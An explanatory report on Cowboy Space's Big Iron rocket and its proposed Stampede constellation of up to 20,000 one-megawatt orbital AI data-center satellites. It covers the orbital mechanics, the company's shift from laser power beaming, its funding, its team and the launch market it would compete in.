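# Cowboy Space's Big Iron rocket and its plan for 20,000 orbital AI data centers

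## What Cowboy Space announced and how an orbital data center is meant to work

Cowboy Space, a company in San Carlos, California, wants to run AI data centers in Earth orbit. On 26 October 2026 its founder and chief executive, Baiju Bhatt, who earlier co-founded the trading platform Robinhood, presented Big Iron, the rocket that would put them there. He spoke in Palo Alto at an event called Big Sky Rising, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026).

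Big Iron has two stages. On most launches, the upper stage carries a satellite to orbit and is then discarded. Cowboy Space wants its upper stage to serve as the satellite, which would stay in orbit, unfold solar panels and run AI processors on about one megawatt of power. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) reports that the company hopes to build up to 20,000 of these satellites, a constellation it calls Stampede, if regulators agree. The first flight would come in late 2028, as *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) also reports. Nexithon Technologies gives the target as December of that year.

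Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer, told Woodburn that the company wants a lot of power in orbit for AI chips and considers its own rocket the most efficient way to get it there. Cowboy Space also plans to sell flights through a program called Big Iron Express, under which outside customers could launch payloads that need up to a megawatt. Yaffe conceded, however, that government customers "want to see a completed rocket" first.

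Twenty thousand satellites of one megawatt each would total 20 gigawatts and form a larger constellation than any now in orbit. The largest today, SpaceX's Starlink internet service, had about 10,000 satellites earlier in 2026, according to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*.

### How two stages reach orbit

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. At Cowboy Space's chosen altitudes of 700 to 1,000 kilometers, it must travel at about 7.4 to 7.5 kilometers per second. Gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up, so it needs enough propellant for a total of roughly 9.4 kilometers per second.

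How much propellant that means follows from the rocket equation:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass before the burn ÷ mass after it)

If a methane-burning engine has an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometers per second, a reasonable round figure, a single-stage rocket could get only 6.8 percent of its liftoff mass to orbit, including its tanks and engines. If the tanks and engines make up 8 percent of the liftoff mass, the rocket cannot reach orbit even with nothing on board.

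Splitting the rocket into two stages changes the calculation. If each stage supplies half the speed, and its empty hardware weighs 8 percent of the rocket's total mass when it ignites, 26 percent of the liftoff mass remains after the first burn. The rocket then drops the first stage's empty tanks and engines, which leaves 18 percent when the upper stage ignites. At the end of the second burn, 4.7 percent of the liftoff mass is in orbit: 3.3 percent payload and 1.4 percent empty upper stage. These are illustrative round numbers, not Big Iron's own, but they show why two stages are usually enough for low orbit, as Foust (2026) notes in *Rolling their own*.

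In the example, nearly a third of what reaches orbit is an empty stage, which the operator has paid to accelerate to orbital speed and no longer needs. SpaceX is trying to recover that hardware by bringing it back to Earth. Foust reports that in mid-November 2026 SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage at the launch site for the first time, though it had not yet flown one twice. Cowboy Space would leave the stage in orbit and make use of its metal there.

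### What the satellite would do in orbit

A data center is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. An orbital data center is a satellite that does the same job with AI processors, and its owner sells the computing to users on the ground or in space. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, received the Stampede application in May 2026. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) describes the system as a set of "in-orbit data centers." Data would travel mainly by laser, between satellites and down to the ground.

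The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first developed these chips to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Running an AI model requires much the same kind of work, so most models now run on GPUs. The largest models are too big for one GPU, so manufacturers build racks, which are cabinets of dozens of GPUs with connections fast enough for them to work as one machine.

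Each Stampede satellite would carry five racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. This equipment is already in commercial use on the ground. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Each NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so five would hold 360. The company has previously given a higher count. In slides presented to FCC officials in June, Yaffe (2026) put 792 GPUs on a one-megawatt satellite, enough to fill eleven racks of 72.

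Each Stampede satellite would need a megawatt of power, about ten times the average output of the International Space Station. Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, told Michigan Public (2026) that the station, the largest power producer in space, averages about 100 kilowatts from solar panels around half the size of a football field.

Each satellite's megawatt is small compared with what data centers on the ground use. Matching one 100-megawatt data center would take a hundred satellites, and matching the biggest AI campuses, which now use a gigawatt or more, would take at least a thousand. De Weck estimated that a 100-megawatt data center in orbit would have to be 500 to 1,000 times the size of the space station, depending on the orbit. He thought it was feasible, but "certainly not in three years." Cowboy Space's plan is easier because it would spread the load over separate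 satellites, so no single structure would have to be that big. The first satellite would still have to produce ten times the space station's power, less than three years after de Weck spoke and, if all goes to plan, on a new rocket's first flight.

### Why the satellites would follow the line between day and night

The power has to come from sunlight, but a satellite in an ordinary low orbit regularly passes through the Earth's shadow. At 700 kilometers, it circles the Earth in about 99 minutes and spends some 35 of them in shadow if its path runs straight across the night side. Running a one-megawatt load for that long takes nearly 600 kilowatt-hours of batteries, about what eight electric cars hold, and the solar panels would have to recharge them on every orbit.

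Cowboy Space has therefore asked for dawn-dusk orbits. A satellite in one of these orbits roughly follows the line between day and night on Earth, so the places below it are always near sunrise or sunset. At an altitude of 700 kilometers, the satellite is in sunlight for nearly the whole orbit.

To stay on that line, the plane of the orbit has to turn as the Earth travels around the Sun. An orbit that faced the Sun squarely in March and kept a fixed orientation in space would be edge-on to it by June. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. The plane has to turn 360 degrees in a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. It does so at a tilt of about 98.2 degrees to the equator for an orbit 700 kilometers up, and about 99.5 degrees for one at 1,000 kilometers, so both orbits pass close to the poles. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous.

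The data centers would receive "near-continuous" solar energy, according to the filing as reported in isstracker.pl's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. Around one of the two solstices, the 23.4-degree tilt of Earth's axis adds to the tilt of the orbit, so part of each orbit passes through Earth's shadow. Each pass lasts up to 19 minutes at an altitude of 700 kilometers and up to 13 minutes at 1,000. The passes occur during about twelve weeks a year at the lower altitude and eight at the higher, and sunlight is unbroken for the rest of the year. During those weeks, the operator would need batteries or would have to throttle the processors for part of every orbit.

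### From the factory to a paying customer

What the company has published adds up to the following life for one satellite.

1. Workers install the GPUs in the upper stage on an assembly line. For this the company has leased a 291,035-square-foot building in Kent, Washington, near Seattle, according to Boyle (2026), in *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area*.
2. Crews at the launch site join the upper stage to a first stage, and the rocket lifts off. The first stage separates and lands for another flight.
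3. The upper stage flies on to its dawn-dusk orbit.
4. Nitrogen, which kept the stage's tanks under pressure during the climb, now pushes out the solar wings. Ammonia carried as propellant becomes the coolant, and the rocket's skin becomes the radiator that sheds the processors' heat into space. Fully open, the satellite measures 132 by 73 meters.
5. Controllers switch on the computers and check them, a step the industry calls commissioning.
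6. A customer sends a job up by laser link, the GPUs run it, and the results come down the same way. The company charges for the computing.

According to Nexithon Technologies, Cowboy Space has argued that this last step could begin with a single satellite in orbit, so the company could earn income before the full constellation is in place.

In the June slides, Yaffe put the time to operation at "weeks" for an orbital data center and "years" for one on the ground. He attributed the delay on the ground to finding a site, getting permits, signing a utility contract and putting up the building, all before the computers arrive. An orbital data center avoids much of that work, but his comparison assumes that the satellite's factory, rocket, launch pad and license are already in place, while the ground project starts from an empty field. Cowboy Space has leased the factory building but is still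 working on the rocket, launch pad and license.

### What exists so far

The table sorts the main parts of the plan by how far each had come in early December 2026.

| Status | Part of the plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flown | Reason-1, a satellite for testing power beaming (sending energy by laser) | In orbit since 1 October 2026 (Woodburn) |
| Tested on the ground | Combustion chamber of the Clydesdale, the first-stage engine | Test at NASA's Stennis Space Center in October 2026 (Woodburn) |
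| Tested on the ground | GPUs under conditions like those in space | Tests by the company, before June 2026 (Yaffe) |
| Designed | Big Iron, with the complete Clydesdale engine | Published dimensions and thrust; no finished rocket (Woodburn) |
| Designed, at least in outline | The one-megawatt satellite | Published size and payload (Woodburn); design unfinished in May (isstracker.pl) |
| Proposed | Stampede, up to 20,000 satellites | FCC accepted the application for review in June (FCC); approval still pending in late October (Woodburn) |
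| Proposed | Several launches a day from the company's own sites | Stated aim (Nexithon Technologies) |

Reason-1, the one item in the top row, has little to do with computing. It rode to orbit with other companies' satellites on a SpaceX rocket and is meant to send power by laser to a receiver on the ground. At the time of the unveiling, Yaffe expected the first attempt within a few weeks and told Woodburn that checks had turned up "zero red flags." A success would be good evidence that the company can build a working satellite and aim a laser from it, but almost no evidence that it can cool a megawatt of processors.

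Reason-2, due in 2027, comes closer, as it would run GPUs in orbit for commercial and government customers. Its work would include weather data for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In the June slides, Yaffe described it as the company's first flight with GPUs, which would run in bursts while engineers measured their performance and the effects of radiation.

About 30 people built and tested the engine's combustion chamber in 90 days, and Yaffe says the company is almost a year ahead of schedule. That is quick work, but the combustion chamber is only the part of the engine where the propellants burn. A complete engine also needs pumps, valves and controls that work together for the whole flight, and Big Iron's first stage needs nine engines. The June schedule put the first firing of a Clydesdale engine through a full mission cycle in the summer of 2027. If that date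 holds, Cowboy Space will have about a year and a half to get from one proven engine to a rocket on the pad.

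## Baiju Bhatt, the company's changes of plan and its investors

Baiju Bhatt studied physics at Stanford University, where he also earned a master's degree in mathematics. He and Vladimir Tenev, a friend from Stanford, started two small trading-technology firms before founding Robinhood in 2013. Its phone app let people trade shares without commission. They ran Robinhood as co-chief executives until November 2020, when Tenev took sole charge and Bhatt became chief creative officer. Bhatt left that job in March 2024 and founded a space company, Aetherflux, the same year. The company had no outside investors until about a year later, according to Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M*.

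### From selling power to selling computing

Aetherflux set out to sell electricity from satellites that would collect sunlight in low orbit and send the energy to receivers on the ground as infrared laser light. Engineers have proposed solar power stations in space since the 1960s, mostly as structures kilometers across in a high orbit that would send power down as microwaves. Laser light has a much shorter wavelength, which keeps the beam narrow enough to use small satellites and receivers, and a company can begin with one of each.

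Reim (2025) reported in *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo* that Aetherflux's first intended customers were the US Defense Department and disaster-relief operations. Such customers often run generators on diesel delivered by truck or aircraft, so they can pay far more per unit of electricity than households do.

Ordinary electricity buyers would be much harder to win. ABI Research's *Caltech Satellite Beams Energy to Space and Earth* estimates $1 to $2 per kilowatt-hour for a system with several collectors in medium orbit and several receivers on Earth, while US electricity retails for less than $0.17. Clouds are also a problem because they block near-infrared light. Overview Energy, a Virginia company that also wants to beam power by laser, plans to build a network of receivers so that at least one is likely to have a clear sky, according to ISS Tracker's *Overview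 Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power*.

In December 2025 Aetherflux announced Galactic Brain, a project that would put its power to a second use, running AI processors in orbit. The following March, Nvidia listed the company among its partners for the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computer designed for satellites. Bhatt explained the decision in SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*, saying that beaming power was "a building block" but the long-term business was to use the power in orbit for AI.

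Rough arithmetic supports him. A one-megawatt satellite in constant sunlight would generate 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $1.5 million at 17 cents each if all of it reached a customer. But suppose the laser turns 40 percent of its electricity into light, 84 percent of that light is on course for the receiver, 80 percent of that gets through a clear atmosphere, and the receiver converts half of what arrives. Then only 13 percent of the electricity reaches the customer, and the year's income falls to about $200,000. Processors on the satellite would use the electricity there and send down only data. If the same megawatt ran 360 GPUs, each rented for $3 an hour all year, it would earn about $9.5 million. The efficiencies and the rental price are round assumptions, and 360 GPUs are expensive, but electricity is plainly the less valuable thing to sell from orbit.

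Much of the earlier work carried over, since the company still needed solar panels, low orbits and accurate lasers, although the lasers would now mainly carry data. In the June slides, Yaffe still described Cowboy Space as building "the first energy grid in space" and listed power beaming as a service alongside computing and data transport. He also reported a partnership with Lockheed Martin on beaming power on the Moon, and the purchase of machinery to make more than 10 megawatts of solar cells. Heat became a bigger problem, because processors turn nearly all their energy into heat that the satellite must shed, whereas a beaming satellite sends part of its energy away as light.

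### The new name and the rocket

On 11 May 2026, Bhatt announced that Aetherflux was now called Cowboy Space and would build its own rocket. He told Payload that the new name "captures the scale of ambition."

Bhatt wanted the company to have its own rocket because launches on other companies' vehicles were scarce and because he wanted to control costs so that the constellation could grow. "This is a critical piece we have to invest in and own," he said. Cowboy Space also argued that a single design for stage and data center would save weight. Starcloud, a rival planning orbital data centers, has chosen to rely on SpaceX's Starship instead, according to SpaceNews.

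Trade reporters differed on how large a change this was. Reim's *Cowboy Space To Build Launch Vehicles, Orbiting AI Data Centers* described the rocket and the data centers as additions to the laser work. Payload called it a pivot, which seems more accurate, since Bhatt said most of the business would shift to launch and computing.

The rocket plan kept the solar power, lasers and processors from the previous plan but dropped the small satellite, which could have shared a launch with dozens of others. In May, the trade publication SatNews gave the expected mass of a Stampede satellite as 20 to 25 metric tons, which would fill a large rocket by itself. Cowboy Space also became much less willing to rely on suppliers. "We're building everything in-house," Bhatt told SpaceNews, although the company's first satellite was a joint effort with the manufacturer Apex.

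### How Reason-1 would send power to the ground

That satellite, Reason-1, tests the original business. In April 2025 Aetherflux promised a 2026 demonstration that would transmit about one kilowatt, and the satellite launched on 1 October 2026. Bhatt told SpaceNews the mission was "a subscale technology demonstrator," sized to show that the physics works.

Cowboy Space finished the laser in 2025. It produces a beam of at least 1.3 kilowatts, according to Yaffe, who also listed telescopes 100 and 200 millimeters wide among the company's own hardware. The telescope's job is to keep the beam tight. Any beam of light spreads as it travels, and it spreads less if it starts out wide:

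width of the spot = 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the telescope

A typical high-power infrared laser has a wavelength of about one micrometer, and satellites on shared SpaceX flights often orbit at an altitude of about 500 kilometers. At that wavelength and altitude, a perfect 200-millimeter telescope directly overhead would light a spot 6 meters wide, and a 100-millimeter one a spot 12 meters wide. Microwaves with a wavelength of 3 centimeters would form a spot 30,000 times as wide from the same telescope, covering an area the size of a small country.

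The satellite would have to keep the beam's 6-meter spot on its target from 500 kilometers away while moving at 7.6 kilometers per second. That takes about the same precision as keeping a light on a shirt button a kilometer away. Laser data links require similarly precise aim, so the test has some bearing on the data centers too.

The receiver would turn the light back into electricity, probably with solar cells matched to the laser's color. Under the assumptions above about the atmosphere and the cells, a receiver as wide as the spot would produce about 440 watts. The light would be about 3 percent as strong as midday sunshine, so the beam would be easier to measure at night. On its best passes, the satellite would stay more than 30 degrees above the horizon for about three and a half minutes. One such pass could deliver at most about 25 watt-hours, enough to charge a phone once or twice.

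Reim's *Star Catcher Demos Laser Power Beaming 1.1 kW* reports that in a 2025 ground test, Star Catcher, a Florida company that wants to sell power to other satellites, sent 1.1 kilowatts to ordinary solar panels more than a kilometer away. Over the test campaign, it delivered more than 10 megajoules, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. By the estimate above, Reason-1 would need more than a hundred good passes to match that, though its beam would cross several hundred times the distance.

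Yaffe's stated goals were to beam power from space to Earth and set distance records. He did not say how many watts the receiver would have to collect. A fair minimum for success would be a measured electrical output that rises when the laser is on and falls when it is off. Output close to the calculated value over several passes would be much stronger evidence, because it would show the pointing and optics work as designed.

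In June, Yaffe called the mission, to the company's knowledge, the first demonstration of power beaming from space to the ground. But in 2023, researchers on Earth had already detected a tiny amount of microwave power sent by a Caltech satellite. The US Naval Research Laboratory also beamed power by laser in space that year, in an experiment on the International Space Station that passed 100 days of operation (Hamisevicz, 2023, *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days*). At the launch in October, Cowboy Space described its mission more narrowly as the first *laser* power beaming from orbit to Earth, which neither experiment contradicts.

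By early December, no report had appeared of the beaming attempt that Yaffe had told Woodburn to expect within weeks.

### Who has paid for it

The venture capital firm Index Ventures led both of the company's announced funding rounds. The Series A, in April 2025, raised $50 million for power beaming. The Series B, announced with the company's new name on 11 May 2026, raised $275 million and valued the company at $2 billion. According to SatNews, that valuation includes the new money, so the round's investors bought just under 14 percent of the company.

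The new investors in the Series B were the venture firms IVP and Blossom Capital, and SAIC, a large contractor to the US government. Fenwick, the company's law firm for the deal, lists the existing backers who invested again as Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Construct Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Interlagos and Bhatt himself. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which Bill Gates founded, invests in technology to cut carbon emissions, a purpose that fit the company's earlier plan to sell solar power more obviously than it fits building methane-burning rockets.

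Published figures for the total raised differ by $40 million. SatNews gives roughly $325 million, the sum of the two announced rounds. Bhatt told SpaceNews that the company had raised around $365 million, and Yaffe used the same figure in the June slides. Both totals can be right if the larger one includes money raised outside the announced rounds. The Series A was the first outside investment, so the extra $40 million cannot have come from earlier investors. Bhatt may have put in some of it at the start, and investors may have added some between the two rounds. Neither he nor Yaffe broke the total down. The higher figure is the better measure of how much the company has had to spend, because it comes from people with access to the company's accounts.

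In the Cowboy Space announcement, Index partner Jan Hammer explained the investment by saying that demand for AI computing and energy was beginning to exceed what could be supplied on the ground. He also cited Bhatt's record at Robinhood and his "lifelong passion for physics." The company itself pointed to the electricity grid, saying in May that a new data center in major US markets can wait five to seven years or more for a connection (Howell, 2026, *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*).

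Yaffe's slides put the opportunity at $6.7 trillion, the amount companies will spend on data centers through 2030, and compare it with a satellite internet market of $8 billion in 2025. The comparison overstates the opportunity for orbital computing because it sets several years of construction spending against a single year's market, and because most of the $6.7 trillion will go to buildings and chips that have nothing to do with space. Still, a very small share of that spending would be a large business for a company of Cowboy Space's size.

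Other investors were making similar bets on Starcloud, which had passed a $1 billion valuation about a month earlier with a $170 million round. Starcloud was seeking at least $200 million more at a $2.2 billion valuation, according to an unnamed source cited by SpaceNews. The AI company Anthropic had just expressed interest in using orbital data centers that SpaceX proposes to build. This was some evidence of demand, but only an expression of interest, and SpaceX is a competitor with its own rockets. Cowboy Space's $2 billion valuation is best read as the price investors put on a chance of success, since the company had yet to put a satellite in orbit when they agreed to it.

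### A team of about 45

Cowboy Space had about 45 employees in June 2026. Yaffe said that about 62 percent of its engineers held a master's degree or a doctorate and that the team had more than 115 years of combined experience in space and laser engineering. For a team of 25 engineers, 115 years would average less than five years each.

The people in charge of launch have more relevant backgrounds than you would expect from that average. Warren Lamont, the head of propulsion, led development of rocket engines and booster stages at Blue Origin. Tyler Grinnell, who runs product delivery and operations, was SpaceX's director of launch operations. Others came from NASA, the satellite maker Astranis and Kuiper, Amazon's satellite internet project. In May the company's satellite engineers were in Seattle, its engine developers were in Los Angeles, and its laser laboratory was at its headquarters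 in San Carlos.

Yaffe is a lawyer who joined in January 2026 from the firm Skadden, where he headed the Palo Alto office. SatNews reports that this is his first job inside a company after more than three decades at large law firms. He runs both operations and legal affairs, which is an unusual combination but a useful one while the company's largest project awaits a license. Cowboy Space has since appointed a chief financial officer, Chithra Perumal, from the space manufacturer Varda, and a global head of sales, John Sarkis.

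About 30 people built the engine's combustion chamber, a number equal to two-thirds of the company's headcount in June. So by October, either the company had hired quickly or most of its employees were working on the rocket.

### Changing course before a product had flown

When Bhatt announced the rocket, the company had not tested its first idea in orbit or sold it. Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* (2026) called the announcement "light on specifics." SpaceNews wrote that Cowboy Space had said little about how it would enter the launch business or fly often enough to sustain a constellation. Bhatt replied that it was too early for finer details and that the company would demonstrate its technology before expanding.

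Nick Warfield, the editorial lead of SatNews, was more sympathetic. He thought the case for owning a rocket was the strong part of the plan, because no other company's rockets could carry so many heavy satellites. In his view, Cowboy Space was trying to solve launch, cooling, data transfer and cost at once by controlling the whole system. If that failed, he wrote, the $275 million would have bought "a very expensive proof that someone has to specialize." Warfield also considered the value of orbital computing settled, which goes too far. Three months later, SatNews listed removing a megawatt of heat among the unsolved problems.

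The changes are defensible because a young company loses little by dropping a plan before it has built factories or signed customers, and because the company moved from beaming, which would earn little, to computing, which could earn much more. Investors who had backed the first plan also put money into the new one, but orbital data centers were attracting a great deal of capital at the time, so their support is weak evidence that the engineering had improved.

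The rocket is harder to defend on those grounds, because building it added a second difficult business to the first. Foust wrote in November that two satellite companies planning their own rockets "may be underestimating the task in front of them." One is a developer of orbital data centers. The other, AST SpaceMobile, has agreed to pay $1.3 billion for rocket engines, a license to make more, and engineering help. That is over three times what Cowboy Space has raised in total.

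Yaffe acknowledged in the small print of the June slides that the long-term business is "heavily dependent" on the company's own launch vehicle. Without one, he wrote, the company would have to keep buying launches from others, with limited capacity and possibly at unfavorable prices. Reason-1 needed only a shared launch, but a satellite that is also the top half of a rocket can't launch that way unless the company redesigns it.

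## Why the company decided to build its own rocket

Cowboy Space's case for building its own rocket is partly that other companies' launches are scarce and expensive, and partly that a shared design would save weight. Bhatt first negotiated with several launch companies but found none with enough capacity for a large constellation at a competitive price, according to Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit*. He expected most rocket companies to concentrate on their own payloads. Fernholz's *Space data centers face rocket shortage* says that even once SpaceX's Starship works, outside customers may wait years for a flight because SpaceX has so many satellites of its own to launch. Bhatt's talks were private, so the best way to check his account is to look at the launch market.

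### What a satellite company could buy in 2026

For most of the past decade, the easy choice was SpaceX's Falcon 9, which flew 165 times in 2025. SpaceX has not formally announced the rocket's retirement, but it no longer accepts bookings for flights after the end of 2028 (Dominik, 2026, *A New Era for Space Launch*). Earlier flights are also hard to get. At a Paris conference in September, executives said privately that it had become practically impossible to buy a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission (Foust, 2026, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*). SpaceX's prospectus suggests that NASA crews and national security payloads will keep flying on it for longer.

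At its expected mass, a Stampede satellite needs a rocket larger than Falcon 9 but smaller than Starship, according to Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers*. Falcon 9's retirement still matters to Cowboy Space because it sends Falcon 9's customers looking for space on the larger rockets.

One of those is Blue Origin's New Glenn, which has not flown since a rocket exploded on the launchpad in May 2026. The company hopes to resume flights in January, according to an internal memo cited in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026). On New Glenn's previous mission, in April, the upper stage left a satellite in an orbit too low for it to be saved. Blue Origin wants to fly an enlarged version more than 100 times a year, but the executive who described that goal in Paris gave no date.

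United Launch Alliance's (ULA) heavy rocket, Vulcan, failed on its fifth flight on 15 November, and none of the 40 Amazon internet satellites it carried reached orbit. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) describes this as ULA's first total failure since Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed the company in 2006. Booster nozzles had malfunctioned on two of Vulcan's four earlier flights, although both delivered their payloads. *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (Wall, 2026) reports that three days after the loss, ULA said too little fuel had reached the first-stage engines, but it had not yet found out why.

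The remaining option is Starship. Dominik notes that by late October, SpaceX had launched it 14 times and put payloads into orbit once. On the fifteenth flight, in November, SpaceX caught the upper stage but again failed to catch the booster. Such progress helps SpaceX first, because the company needs Starship for new Starlink satellites, its own Starmind orbital data centers, and NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon. The early vehicles will also release satellites through a narrow slot, which suits SpaceX's own flat satellites but not most other companies' designs. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but Foust writes that its availability is unclear.

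Several younger companies want to fill the gap. Stoke Space raised $1 billion in September, nearly three times everything Cowboy Space has raised, and hopes to first launch its Nova rocket in early 2027. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) reports that a second version of Nova would lift 15 tons to low orbit, still too little for a Stampede satellite. Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES who now invests in space companies, estimates in *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster* (2026) that two other new rockets, Rocket Lab's Neutron and Relativity Space's Terran R, may not fly regularly until 2033 or 2034.

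Before the Vulcan failure, the market research firm Quilty Space projected a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, with 2028 the worst year. Events since May have made Bhatt's complaint about scarce launches look better founded.

Big Iron is not a good solution to the launch shortage. Novelly reports Quilty's finding that established rocket makers typically made their first flights two to four years behind schedule. A similar delay would move Big Iron's first flight from late 2028 to between late 2030 and late 2032. By then, SpaceX and Blue Origin may have spare launch capacity.

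The size of Stampede gives Cowboy Space a better argument for building its own rocket. At one satellite per flight, even a rocket that flew as often as Falcon 9 did in 2025 would need 121 years to launch all 20,000. No company sells launches on that scale, and the two most likely to do so one day, SpaceX and Blue Origin, plan data-center constellations of their own. The argument is much weaker for the first few satellites, which would be enough to find out whether customers want the service. If Cowboy Space designed those satellites to fit another rocket, it could look for conventional launches.

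### How much mass a shared design saves

The company's other argument is about weight. A conventional satellite has its own body, called a bus, and an adapter that attaches it to the rocket. Both add mass, as do the radiators that a satellite full of processors needs. Yaffe told Woodburn that a company launching such a satellite is "paying for that same metal twice," because the rocket's upper stage already has a large metal skin that could shed heat.

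The published figures allow a rough estimate of the saving. Cowboy Space says Big Iron will lift more than 15 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit, while reports in May put the satellite at 20 to 25 tons. The figures are consistent if the satellite's weight includes an empty stage of 5 to 10 tons. If the stage weighs 7 tons, for example, 3 tons of it might replace the bus, adapter and radiators that a separate satellite would need. A separate satellite with the same 15 tons of other equipment would then weigh 18 tons, so its rocket would have to lift 20 percent more payload. The other 4 tons of the stage, including the engine, would have no use in orbit, as on any other rocket.

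A saving of that size would help, but it would hardly justify a new rocket by itself. It also depends on the alternative. If a rocket's upper stage would be thrown away anyway, its metal can be reused for free. SpaceX intends to land Starship's upper stage and fly it again. The stage must carry a heat shield and landing propellant, which reduces its payload, but SpaceX would not have to build a new one for every launch. Cowboy Space would have to build a new upper stage, including the engine, for each satellite. If SpaceX can refly its stages cheaply and often, much of Cowboy Space's advantage disappears.

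Bhatt sees another benefit in focusing on a single market, according to PoweredByAI. Engineers who know exactly what their rocket will carry can leave out features that other customers would want. But they have less freedom to change the computers or solar panels, because doing so may affect the rocket's weight and balance.

### What rival data-center companies have chosen

Cowboy Space's main rivals either own a rocket or are waiting for someone else's. SpaceX has applied to the FCC for up to a million data-center satellites, and Starmind's reported design would supply each with 250 kilowatts. Blue Origin applied in March 2026 for 51,600 under the name Project Sunrise. Starcloud has asked for 88,000 and has described a satellite of about 200 kilowatts that would fit Starship's slot. Google's Project Suncatcher is still a research program, and its published study uses the example of 81 satellites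 flying close together.

| Company | Satellites | Power per satellite | Rocket | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy Space | Up to 20,000 | 1 megawatt | Big Iron (its own) | First flight in late 2028 |
| SpaceX | Up to 1 million | 250 kilowatts, as reported | Starship (its own) | — |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | About 200 kilowatts | Starship (bought) | Depends on access to Starship |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | — | New Glenn (its own) | — |
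| Google Suncatcher | 81 in the example cluster | — | Starship or New Glenn (Universe Magazine) | Mid-2030s (Universe Magazine) |

Satellite counts alone are a poor measure of the size of these plans. Starcloud's 88,000 satellites, at 200 kilowatts each, would total 17.6 gigawatts, slightly less than Stampede's 20. SpaceX's million would total 250 gigawatts. All of these are upper limits in applications, and a company can ask for far more satellites than it ever builds.

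Starcloud is the most useful comparison, since it is also a startup without a working rocket. It is designing a small, flat satellite for Starship, so it can spend all its money on the data center instead of developing a launch vehicle. But this makes it dependent on SpaceX, its largest competitor. SpaceX could delay Starcloud's flights or price them high enough to protect Starmind, and Starcloud would have few alternatives. Google is under less pressure because it has a profitable business on the ground and a target in the mid-2030s, so it can wait to see which rockets become cheap.

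### AST SpaceMobile bought its engines

The closest parallel to Cowboy Space's decision is AST SpaceMobile's plan to build its own reusable rocket. AST makes large satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, including BlueBird 7, which New Glenn stranded in April. AST lost $126 million on that satellite after insurance, according to Jspace News' *AST SpaceMobile plans its own reusable rocket for late 2028* (2026). Three more BlueBirds, which the company shipped to Cape Canaveral in September, were still waiting for a launch date from SpaceX in November.

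On 6 November, AST announced that it would build a reusable rocket, Blacklift, to carry up to five BlueBirds at a time. It has three stages, an unusual choice for low orbit, and AST expects it to lift 20 tons. The first flight is due in late 2028, like Big Iron's. But AST will not develop the engines. It is buying them from Firefly Aerospace, in a deal worth about $1.3 billion:

- about $800 million, half in cash and half in AST shares, for a permanent license to manufacture two Firefly engines, Miranda and Vira
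- $250 million for the engines of the first three rockets
- $250 million for three years of engineering help

Firefly will supply 36 engines for those three rockets, 12 for each, according to *Firefly Aerospace Signs Engine and Licensing Deal Worth More Than $1.3 Billion* (Corbit, 2026). The engines work out at about $7 million each.

AST's chief executive, Abel Avellan, argues that buying engines lets the company skip most of the usual development time. Engines often delay a new rocket because engineers have to fire them repeatedly, find what breaks and change the design. Firefly had run more than 170 hot-fire tests of Miranda by 10 November. Cowboy Space had tested only Clydesdale's combustion chamber.

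Miranda does have a lead, but AST overstates it by saying the engine design has "proven flight heritage." A related engine has flown on Firefly's small Alpha rocket, but Miranda has not flown yet, and neither has Eclipse, the Firefly rocket designed around it. AST also has to design the tanks, structure and software, and learn to land and reuse the rocket.

Cowboy Space could not have afforded the same deal, since the license alone costs more than twice what the company has raised. Buying engines indefinitely would not suit its plan either, because each Big Iron launch would leave at least one engine in orbit permanently. At $7 million apiece, 20,000 engines would cost $140 billion. A large order would bring the price down, but Cowboy Space clearly needs a cheap engine it can make itself. For the first few flights, when speed matters more than the price of each engine, AST's approach looks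 better.

### The risk of building and the risk of waiting

The record of other rocket makers helps explain Foust's warning that both companies may be underestimating the task. Stoke, Firefly and Relativity have each worked for years on similar rockets and have yet to bring them into service. ULA, despite decades of experience, lost a Vulcan on the rocket's fifth flight. When AST unveiled Blacklift, about two years before its planned first launch, Foust saw animations and engine videos but no rocket hardware.

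Cowboy Space is taking a larger risk than AST. AST already has working satellites that fit on other companies' rockets. It expects enough launches by the end of 2028 for more than 100 satellites in total, and it needs only about 90 for continuous service in all its target markets. If Blacklift is late, AST can still build its network, provided its suppliers deliver. Cowboy Space has much less money and has to develop an engine, a rocket and a new kind of satellite at the same time. It has no other way to launch its satellites if the rocket is late.

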